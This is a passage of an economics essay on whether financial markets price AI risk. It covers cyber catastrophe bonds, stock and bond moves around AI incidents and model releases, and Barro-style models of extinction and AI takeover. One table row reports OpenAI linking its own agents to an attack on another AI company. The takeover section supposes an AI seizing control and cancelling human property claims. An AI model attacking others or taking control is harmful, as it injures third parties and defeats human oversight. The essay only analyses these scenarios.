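The class A spread is 8.5 times the expected loss. If the modelled loss is correct, the pricing rule implies that investors give the event a weight of roughly 8.5. With θ at 4, that would mean they expect to be about 41 percent poorer when it happens. Even the class C spread implies that they expect to be about a third poorer.

A billion-dollar loss at one insurer would barely affect most households, so most of the spread must compensate investors for something else. Investors may think the model understates the risk, which is reasonable when there have been so few large cyber losses. They may want compensation for owning a bond that is hard to sell. The buyers may also be specialist funds with a lot of money in similar bonds, in which case the loss would hurt them much more than it would hurt a typical household.

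Changes in the spread are also hard to interpret. Artemis calculates that Beazley's three bonds from 2024 paid an average spread of 12.25 percent on an expected loss of 1.15 percent. The three classes of the latest bond pay an average spread of 8.83 percent on an expected loss of 1.39 percent. Investors accepted a lower spread for more modelled risk while AI was getting better at hacking. Artemis reports the view that insurers no longer have to pay as much of an "innovation premium" to attract buyers to a new kind of bond.

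Investor demand was also strong for catastrophe bonds of every kind. Swissinfo's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* puts the risk premium for the whole market at about 5.2 percent, down from roughly 11 percent in early 2023. Hurricanes dominate that market, so lower cyber risk would not explain the decline.

The cause could become even harder to identify. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these deals, says in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) that insurers increasingly combine property and cyber risks in one bond. An investor in such a bond receives a single spread for both.

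### Losses that strike every customer at once

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of losing $1 million this year, it can expect about 100 claims. It will almost never see more than 140, so $140 million is almost always enough to cover them.

Now suppose that all 10,000 customers depend on the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that it fails for everyone. Each customer faces the same risk as before, and expected claims still total $100 million. But in the year the software fails, the insurer owes $10 billion and has only $140 million, so it can pay just 1.4 cents on the dollar. A customer who understood this would pay very little for the policy.

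Insurers deal with the problem partly by excluding such losses. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of public power and telecommunications networks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market where Beazley does much of its business, has also required them to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. An AI-caused blackout might therefore cost cyber insurers and investors in their bonds much less than it cost everyone else.

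Some insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies without cover for AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In 2025, however, insurers at Lloyd's began to sell a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when a company's AI tool malfunctions. It covers problems at a single company, such as a chatbot giving bad answers, which are far smaller than a national blackout.

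In 2023, Lloyd's published a scenario for a much larger loss, in which a cyberattack on a major payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. A loss that size could overwhelm insurers, but it is only about 0.6 percent of world output over the period, too small to be a disaster in Barro's sense. Even if the whole loss fell in one year, a 1 percent yearly chance of it would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the equity premium.

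Catastrophe bonds avoid the danger that the insurer can't pay, because investors put up the money beforehand, but the bonds can pay out only that amount. Gallin (2025), in *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*, reports that Beazley had $670 million of cyber bonds and more than $1 billion of other cover for large cyber losses, which the company called the biggest programme in the market. The Geneva Association counted about $800 million of cyber risk transferred through the early bonds from all issuers.

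American households spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so a 15 percent fall would cost them about $3 trillion. The catastrophe bond market, at $60 billion, could replace 2 percent of that, and most of its money is committed to covering storms and earthquakes. A bigger market would help some people, but it couldn't protect everyone, because investors' money is also a claim on the same shrunken economy.

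Data centres are already testing these limits on a smaller scale. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* describes projects worth tens of billions of dollars that insurers can't cover on their own. Brokers have discussed catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for a single site or group of sites, mainly to cover natural disasters.

### Stock prices after the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several security incidents, OpenAI paused some of its training, and the heads of leading companies called for slower development. The table shows three trading days close to this news.

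| Trading day | AI news | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Two days earlier, OpenAI had linked its own agents to an attack on another AI company | −0.1% | −0.6% | Company earnings due, higher oil prices |
| 14 September | Over the weekend, heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown | −0.5% | −0.6% | Higher oil prices, expected rise in interest rates |
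| 28 September | OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models | −0.8% | −0.9% | Bond yields at their highest since 2007, oil, the war with Iran |

The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower as investors await technology earnings* attributes the July decline to earnings and oil, and doesn't mention the incident. Chip stocks rose that day. This is weak evidence that traders were indifferent to the incident, because they may have reacted on another day, as the details came out.

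The September slowdown calls had a clearer effect. They came on a Saturday, so American stock markets could first react on Monday 14 September. According to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), an index of chip makers fell 5.9 percent and Nvidia, the largest, fell 3.4 percent. Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama (2026) report in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* that chip stocks were already 14 percent below their June level before the announcement.

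An index of software companies rose 3.3 percent (finanzen.at, *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower*, 2026), and Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet also rose (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). A greater fear of disaster should have hurt nearly all stocks. Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet buy huge quantities of chips and could save money if the race slowed down. A slowdown would also help software companies by delaying competition from AI.

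The pattern looks like investors revising their forecasts of who will profit from AI, and several analysts read it that way. In Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Matt Maley of Miller Tabak says investors would naturally become less enthusiastic if the returns from AI came later. Max Kettner of HSBC calls the fears "overblown" and thinks slower building could eventually make AI companies more profitable.

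It is hard to separate AI's effect on the whole market from that of oil. The finanzen.at report attributes most of the day's movement in the main indices to the oil price, which jumped after Saudi Arabia closed a pipeline, then fell back. Traders also put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at about 90 percent.

The effect of the training pause is even harder to isolate. OpenAI had disclosed it by Friday 25 September, when stocks rose, and much of the press coverage followed over the weekend. On Monday, finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) listed the pause among the reasons for the decline and reported that Micron, Intel, Qualcomm and Arm had fallen by as much as 8.7 percent. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026), which carries an American agency report, attributed the decline to bond yields and oil and left AI out.

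Nvidia gained 1.7 percent on the same day, after it announced a very large share buyback. Meta lost almost 5 percent. finanzen.at attributed the fall to a court defeat, while Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) attributed it to a new executive's appointment. Since the two outlets gave different reasons for one company's fall, their explanations for the whole market deserve some caution.

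More bad news came that evening with a report that OpenAI had shelved its next model after safety tests. *U.S. Stocks Finish Choppy Trading Day Modestly Lower* (2026) describes the next trading session as directionless.

Other news about AI companies moved their shares much more than the training pause seems to have. On 8 October, a fund of chip stocks fell 3.4 percent, its worst day since 14 September, after OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *Chip, Cloud Stocks Edge Up Overnight After OpenAI’s $50B Revenue Figure* explains that an earlier figure of $70 billion had included its partners' sales. In November, Nvidia dropped 9.7 percent in early trading when its chief executive resigned during an investigation, according to KSL's *A drop for Nvidia's stock weighs on the US market*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks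 trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* attributes another fall in December to worries about AI profits and about Nvidia's chips reaching China.

### How large a change in risk would show up?

A small change in the market doesn't prove that investors ignored the incidents. In the earlier calculation based on Wachter's model, stock prices fell by about 14 percent when the yearly chance of a 30 percent disaster rose permanently from 2 to 3 percent. If the chance rose only from 2 to 2.1 percent, prices would fall by about 1.7 percent.

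A market with a standard deviation of 16 percent a year typically moves about 1 percent a day, so a fall has to exceed roughly 2 percent to stand out from noise. An incident could add a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster, a large increase for one piece of news, and its effect on the S&P 500 might still be too small to detect.

Options and corporate bonds would be a better place to look. If investors had become more afraid of a power or payments failure, index puts with low strikes should have become more expensive relative to other puts. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay over the government's rate, should have widened most for electricity companies and banks. A researcher would have to measure both within hours of the news and subtract the usual effects of oil prices and interest rates. Put prices alone would show only that investors feared a crash,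 but together with credit spreads they could indicate what kind of disaster investors feared.

Insurers showed little alarm during these months. In July, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reported that Man Group, an investment manager, believed cyber bonds could cope with the arrival of an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. By 7 September, no insurer had sold a new cyber catastrophe bond that year in the usual format for large investors, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026).

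The rating agency S&P attributed that absence to reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) offering so much cyber cover that there was little need for bonds (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). The absence need not reflect fear among investors. Reinsurers who expected an imminent AI-caused catastrophe would presumably have offered less cover or charged much more, unless they were counting on their exclusions to keep them from paying for it.

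## AI takeover and human extinction

If an AI system killed everyone, or took control and stopped honouring human property rights, nobody could collect on any asset. The risk could still affect prices beforehand, since people who doubt they have a future have less reason to save.

### Two probabilities in Barro's formulas

In Barro's 2005 paper, p is the yearly probability that output falls sharply while people survive and keep their property, and q is the yearly probability that the world ends. This section follows the paper in measuring the fall in logarithms, so b is the fall in the log of output, and a disaster leaves output at e^(−b) times its earlier level. If output halves, b is 0.69.

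As in the two-future example, a chance of the end lowers all prices in the same proportion, here by the factor e^(−q), the chance that the world lasts the year. The yearly return on every asset therefore rises by q. Survivable disasters have the same effects as in the earlier premium formula, so

risk-free rate = impatience + θ × growth − ½θ²σ² + q − p(e^(θb) − 1),

stock return = impatience + θ × growth − ½θ²σ² + θσ² + q − p·e^(−b)(e^(θb) − 1).

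Subtracting the risk-free rate from the stock return removes q and leaves

equity premium = θσ² + p(e^(θb) − 1)(1 − e^(−b)).

With θ at 3 and disasters that halve output, e^(θb) is 8, so each percentage point of p lowers the risk-free rate by 7 points and adds 3.5 points to the premium. Each point of q raises the risk-free rate by 1 point and doesn't change the premium, but it does lower stock prices. In Barro's baseline, raising q from 0 to 1 percent lowers the price-earnings ratio from 24.7 to 19.6.

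Returns can be measured only in years when the world still exists. Suppose bills would return 2 percent if there were no risk of extinction, and the annual probability of extinction, q, is 1 percent. Bills will then return about 3 percent in every year the world survives. Averaged over all futures, including those in which the bill pays nothing, the return is 0.99 × 1.03 − 1, or about 2 percent. The extra percentage point is fair compensation for the risk of extinction, but that loss can never appear in a record of returns, unlike the devaluation of the Mexican peso, which a longer record eventually included.

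Barro treats a universal loss of property rights the same way as extinction because a possible future affects an asset's price through its payoff multiplied by a weight for how much people would want money then. Extinction makes the weight zero because nobody is left to want money, while such a general default makes the payoff zero, however much people want money. Output doesn't fall in his version of a general default, so somebody must still own the economy's assets, and he imagines a reform that hands them out at random. A household's share wouldn't depend on whether it had saved, so it has no reason to save for that future.

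### A takeover that leaves people alive

An AI takeover would probably make people poorer as well as voiding their claims. If so, even a tiny chance of recovering part of the claims' value could matter a great deal.

Suppose there is a small chance q of a takeover, after which owners expect to recover a fraction r of what they are owed, and the weight on that future is w. Compared with a world without this risk, the price of a safe bill changes by

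q × (r × w − 1).

The risk lowers the bill's price, and so raises interest rates, only if r is less than 1/w. With θ at 4, this gives:

| Consumption after the takeover, share of normal | Weight | Expected recovery above which interest rates fall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.16 | 32% |
| 50% | 16 | 6% |
| 25% | 256 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

In the last row, the takeover risk would make bonds more valuable to an investor who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that they would still pay in full after a takeover. She would treat a takeover as a survivable disaster and save for it.

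Investors are unlikely to have expectations this precise. The recoveries on Russian and Chinese claims came from buyers and governments outside the country, and a global takeover would leave no outside buyers or governments. An AI system that controlled the world's factories and had no use for human money would have little reason to pay bondholders, so zero may be a reasonable estimate of the recovery. But a company or government that controlled the AI system might honour some claims and cancel others. Investors would then care which assets they owned, and the premium on the less protected ones would return.

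### A catastrophe that kills some investors

An AI-designed pandemic, for example, might kill many people and leave the rest poor. An investor has to consider both the chance that she will be dead and the chance that she will be alive and need money. If the catastrophe kills a fraction k of people at random and leaves the survivors with a fraction c of their former consumption, the weight on it is

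(1 − k) × c^(−θ).

Suppose that θ is 4, and that the catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would halve the survivors' consumption. The survivors inherit the shares of the dead, but total dividends shrink with the population. The bill still pays in full, and the investor doesn't care who gets her money if she dies.

| Share of people killed | Weight | Change in bill return, points | Extra return on stocks in calm years, points |
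|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | −15 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 8 | −7 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.16 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |

When the catastrophe kills nine people in ten, the fear of being poor and the likelihood of being dead almost cancel in their effect on bill returns, so the risk would not be visible in interest rates alone.

A larger fall in survivors' consumption can more than offset the effect of even this many deaths on the weight. If nine in ten people died and the survivors were left with a quarter of their former consumption, the weight would be 25.6, higher than if consumption halved and nobody died. The investor would also give the catastrophe more weight if she wanted to provide for children who might outlive her.

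The assumption that bills keep their value is much less plausible here than for a depression. A government that had lost nine-tenths of its taxpayers would struggle to repay its debts in money that still had purchasing power, and bills would then lose their value along with stocks.

### The jump between near-starvation and extinction

The model behaves strangely as survivors get poorer. The table takes a disaster that kills nobody and has a yearly chance of one in 10,000, with θ at 4:

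| Consumption after the disaster, share of normal | Addition to the premium, points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 5% | 1,520 |
| Extinction | 0 |

The premium grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, but falls to zero if everybody dies. Two scenarios that most people would regard as almost equally bad therefore have very different effects on prices.

A payoff after extinction is worth nothing to a buyer today, whatever the utility function, because a dollar can't make extinction any less bad. People might give up most of what they own to prevent extinction, but stocks and bonds don't prevent it.

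The explosion just before extinction does depend on the utility function. The formula c^(−θ) multiplies the weight by 16 each time consumption halves, no matter how little is left. Real people would starve. Suppose everyone can survive on a fifth of normal consumption, nobody can survive on a tenth, and the chance of surviving falls evenly in between. After multiplying by the chance of survival, the weight is 625 at a fifth of normal consumption, rises to a peak of about 1,050 near 13 percent, and then falls to zero at a tenth. The jump has become a steep hill. (This leaves out the extra value that money would have if it kept someone alive, which would make the hill higher.)

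Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that the problem is broader than a few imagined disasters, because investors don't know how variable economic growth is and have to estimate it from a limited record. Once they allow for this uncertainty, the bell curve for growth becomes a distribution with fat tails, in which probability falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme. Barro leaves this kind of learning out of his model but remarks that it has effects similar to those of rare disasters.

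Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of normal. With fat tails of a plausible shape, the chance of a fall to a hundredth might be one in 8,000, and the chance of a fall to a thousandth one in 27,000. At θ = 4, the weights on these outcomes are ten thousand, a hundred million and a trillion. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 10, 12,500 and 37 million. The sum grows without limit as larger falls are included, so the price of a safe bond is infinite. Barro and Jin's curve gave a finite premium as long as θ was below 4, but with these tails, any positive θ makes the bond price infinite.

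William Nordhaus replied in 2011, in a debate about climate change, that the result requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. It would also imply that people should pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk of ruin, which they plainly don't do. Robert Pindyck showed that a limit on marginal utility removes the infinity, and that fat tails then need not matter more than thin ones. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary and suggested deriving it from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

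The critics are right that the infinity is artificial, but the size of the premium then depends heavily on where the consumption floor is set. The one-in-10,000 disaster can add at most 5 percentage points to the premium if the floor is a fifth of normal consumption, and up to 90 if it is a tenth. Nobody has data on how investors value money under such conditions. The model is therefore much more reliable for extinction, which adds nothing to the premium, than for near-extinction.

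### Should extinction risk raise interest rates?

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that low interest rates are evidence that investors expect neither extinction nor explosive growth. People who expect to die soon or become much richer would rather spend now than save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return.

Their main numerical example assumes impatience of 1 percent a year and θ of 1, so growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. Stock prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

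Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had put the conclusion more starkly in a January 2023 post, arguing that because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either advanced AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), who study AI's effect on interest rates, report that the 2026 version of the paper still concludes that rapid growth and existential risk would each raise long-term real rates.

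These are large effects if investors are nearly certain, but much smaller ones if they are not. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and there is some chance of extinction or explosive growth before then. At worst, the payment is worth nothing to the owner in those futures. If the other futures stay as they were, a 10 percent chance can therefore lower the bond's price by at most 10 percent. Spread over 30 years, that is a small change in its yield:

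| Chance of extinction or explosive growth within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year yield, points a year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median response from machine-learning researchers was a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. If bond investors agreed and expected it within 30 years, the yield would rise by about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary news about inflation and government borrowing can easily move it that much. Low real rates are therefore good evidence against a widespread belief that AI will probably transform or end the world soon, but weak evidence against a widespread belief that it might.

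### The evidence on growth and saving

Chow and colleagues used forecasts for 89 countries to test the link between growth and interest rates. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds where these existed, and elsewhere subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. When expected growth was one point higher, the real rate was between 0.2 and 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53.

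Real rates tended to rise with expected growth, as the theory predicts, but changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. The main results also exclude cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to limit noise. That is sensible for ordinary data, but an AI boom would be a much larger change than any left in the sample. A test of whether growth *causes* higher rates, using news about patents, was still unfinished in the 2023 draft.

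The evidence on death is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, correcting people's overly pessimistic beliefs about survival led them to invest more in crops and livestock. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

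These studies support the idea that people invest less if they expect to die sooner, but their subjects expected the rest of the world to go on. A person with a fatal illness may still save for her children, whereas extinction would remove that reason. Extinction risk could therefore reduce saving more than these studies suggest.

The closest evidence comes from the Cold War. Barro cites a 1993 study by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod to support the idea that people save less when they fear the end of the world. The 2023 draft seems to reverse the study's finding. It cites the study as evidence that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, which would count against the theory. Barro's reading must be right, because the study's title refers to "diminished expectations of nuclear war and increased personal savings". The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a survey of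 431 people, and those who worry about war may differ from others in many ways.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Some objections challenge the idea that growth from AI would raise interest rates, but they would not stop extinction risk from raising them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. As Chow and colleagues acknowledge, growth may bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI led to a treatment that added decades to life, people might save eagerly to buy it even if they expected to be rich. People who care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours would also have little reason to spend more now if everybody were about to get richer.

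Inequality is a more serious problem for inferring beliefs about AI from bond yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the risk-free rate falls to almost zero and the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20. As in the displacement models, the people who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer while the economy grows rapidly.

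Other assumptions reverse the result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that interest rates rise substantially beforehand. The direction in which rates move therefore depends on who owns the AI and how they come to own it, which bond prices don't show.

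Fear of extinction gives someone a reason to save more only if the money would improve her chances of surviving, for example by paying for a shelter. She might plan only for the futures in which she survives, since her savings are useless in the others, but the pricing rule already includes this reasoning. If she has a 70 percent chance of surviving, a payment she can use only if she survives is worth 70 percent of what it would be if her survival were certain.

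### Why a flat interest rate is ambiguous

An AI system powerful enough to cause extinction could presumably also cause a disaster that people would survive. Fear of extinction raises interest rates, while fear of a survivable disaster lowers them. If the survivable disaster would halve consumption and θ is 4, each percentage point of its yearly probability p lowers the risk-free rate by 15 percentage points. A yearly probability of 0.1 percent would therefore offset a yearly extinction risk of 1.5 percent. Over 30 years, a 3 percent chance of the survivable disaster would offset a 36 percent chance of extinction, leaving the risk-free rate unchanged.

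The equity premium could in principle distinguish them, because only survivable disasters raise it. In this example it would rise by about 0.75 percentage points. Even with 90 years of American data, the standard error of the premium was 1.76 percentage points, so the increase would be very hard to detect.

Barro uses the same two effects to explain why both real interest rates and price-earnings ratios were low in the United States during parts of the world wars. In his baseline, if a war raises p from 1 to 1.5 percent and q from 0 to 2.5 percent, the risk-free rate falls from 2.6 to 1.8 percent, the equity premium rises from 3.4 to 5.0 points, and the price-earnings ratio drops from 24.7 to 19.4. Here q mainly represents a general default. The example needs both increases, because a rise in p alone would have made stocks more expensive and a rise in q alone would have raised interest rates.

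The explanation is neat, but p and q can take whatever values fit. Barro considered using the Doomsday Clock, on which a group of scientists shows how close they think the world is to catastrophe, as a separate measure of nuclear risk. He decided against it because he thought politics influenced the settings. There is no better measure of AI risk.

### Long-term real yields

Chow and colleagues report that the 10-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent in the United States and −0.2 percent in Britain. Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent for most of 2025. In September 2026, ordinary US bond yields, which include expected inflation, reached their highest level since 2007, so long-term real yields have probably risen too.

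A real yield of 2.5 percent is close to what the simple formula gives for impatience of 1 percent, θ of 1 and ordinary growth, so it can include little extra return unless something else is holding yields down. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

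A Reuters columnist has since suggested that long-term bonds may finally be adjusting to AI, citing both companies' enormous planned spending on it and inflation caused by oil prices. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise real rates even if nobody expects explosive growth or extinction, so a rise in yields would be as hard to interpret as no change.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

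Short periods around AI news should contain fewer of these other influences. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They expected investors to learn something about the pace of progress from each release.

Yields fell around model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The decline usually started 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which could mean that information had leaked, since some outsiders test models early.

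To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In a second test, they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields backward or forward in time. Finally, they divided the releases by how forecasts for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a site where volunteers predict future events. The predicted date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

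The table gives the probability of changes at least this large if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with faster progress | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with faster progress | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with slower progress | 15 | 98% | 100% |
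| 13 with slower progress | 30 | 74% | 100% |

The result for faster progress is fairly strong over the shorter period and weaker over the longer one. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and the study has to assume that the effects of different releases add up. One release came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Dropping any single date changes the result little, but dropping some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

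Neither Nvidia's shares nor the S&P 500 showed a clear pattern around the releases. This is odd if investors were learning something important about AI. A change in interest rates could have offset a change in expected profits, but that would be a coincidence.

### What could explain the fall in yields?

With a single representative household and θ = 2, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it would have lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the declines would total 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively.

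Both explanations are hard to accept. For the yearly chance of extinction or abundance to fall by 2.93 percentage points, it must have been at least 2.93 percent in 2022, which implies about a 58 percent chance over 30 years. Investors would also have had to become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about abundance, on news that AI was advancing faster.

Andrews and Farboodi also test the extinction explanation by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability shouldn't change the price of one relative to the other. Around the releases, ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of nine years or more, so something other than the chance of extinction must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

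Displacement explains the direction better. If faster AI would enrich the owners of risky assets and leave bondholders poorer, bondholders would pay more for safety. Ricardo Caballero offers an explanation that doesn't depend on fear, in which AI makes wealthy households richer and they save much of the gain. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that growth from AI would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against their explanation.

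Fear of a survivable AI disaster would also lower yields. None of these possibilities explains why yields didn't rise when progress was slower than expected. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases may not have been bad news in every respect. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose slightly on average even around those 13 releases.

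In a later study, Daniel Björkegren finds that yields fall around releases of proprietary models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors may therefore care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it improves.

### Can a risk that nobody can hedge affect prices?

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin, chief strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, estimated a 10 percent chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within a year. He still advised investors to stay in stocks, arguing that the contents of their portfolios wouldn't matter if such a war began.

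Barro's formulas support this advice for an investor who has already decided how much to invest. The premium doesn't depend on q, so a higher chance of the world ending gives her no reason to switch from stocks to bonds. But she should reconsider how much to invest. If everyone had agreed with Berezin, people would have wanted to spend more right away, and one-year interest rates would have risen by about 10 percentage points. One-year US Treasury bills yielded less than 2 percent at the time, so most investors must have thought that such a war was much less likely or that they would survive it.

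Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has asked people who think AI will probably kill everyone why they aren't shorting the market (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). The obvious reply is that they couldn't collect their winnings if everyone were dead.

That reply is incomplete, because a short seller can profit as soon as other investors start to fear extinction. In Barro's baseline, stocks lose about 21 percent of their value if investors come to believe in a permanent 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The short seller could then buy the shares back and spend the profit before any extinction.

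But she has to get the timing right. Suppose she sells $100 of shares, and stocks then return 7 percent a year for ten years before other investors become afraid. Buying the shares back would cost $197, or $156 after a 21 percent fall. Even if she earned 2.5 percent a year on her $100, she would have only $128. AI profits could push share prices up for years before a catastrophe, and a sudden takeover might happen before other investors become afraid.

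Betting against long-term bonds fits Chow and colleagues' argument better, since explosive growth and extinction risk should both raise real yields. If real yields rose from 2.5 to 4.5 percent, a 30-year inflation-linked bond paying 2.5 percent interest would lose about a third of its price. But fear of a survivable disaster or displacement could lower yields instead. An investor who made this bet before each release in Andrews and Farboodi's study would, on average, have lost money when AI progressed faster than expected.

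A believer could also borrow and spend now, which doesn't depend on anyone else becoming afraid. But lenders want collateral and won't lend to her at the government's rate, which limits how much she can borrow. A few people with strong beliefs and ordinary incomes therefore can't move the bond market very far. Their failure to short the market is poor evidence that they don't believe what they say.

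The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the nearest thing to a test of how markets react to a sudden fear of extinction. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), whom Chow and colleagues cite, concluded from share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war. But share prices might not have fallen much even if investors had feared one, because those who expected a war to kill everyone would have had no reason to prefer cash to shares. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments that were secret at the time to compare companies, and found that shares fell more for those whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. This suggests that some investors were preparing for a war they expected to survive.
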